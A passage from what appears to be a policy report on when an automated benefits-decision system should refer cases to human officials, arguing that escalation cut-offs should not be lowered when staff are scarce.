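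On this evidence, selective referral makes better use of limited staff when decisions are numerous and easy to correct, as long as the authority keeps auditing the decisions the system makes alone. A person should review every case when a mistake could do serious or lasting harm and there are few enough cases to read properly. Most authorities will have both kinds of decision and can combine the two approaches.

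Staff shortages can undermine even a well-tested trigger. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that agents working for the same person compete for that person's attention, so whether one agent should ask depends partly on what the others need. It mentions customer-service agents at OpenTable, a restaurant booking company, whose escalation thresholds can change when staff are scarce. That is reasonable for restaurant bookings, where a poor answer does little harm. If the benefits authority lowered its cut-off from 0.90 to 0.80 in a busy week, files that needed an official the week before would go through without one, although the risk to those applicants had not changed. It would be safer to let the files wait and continue existing payments in the meantime.
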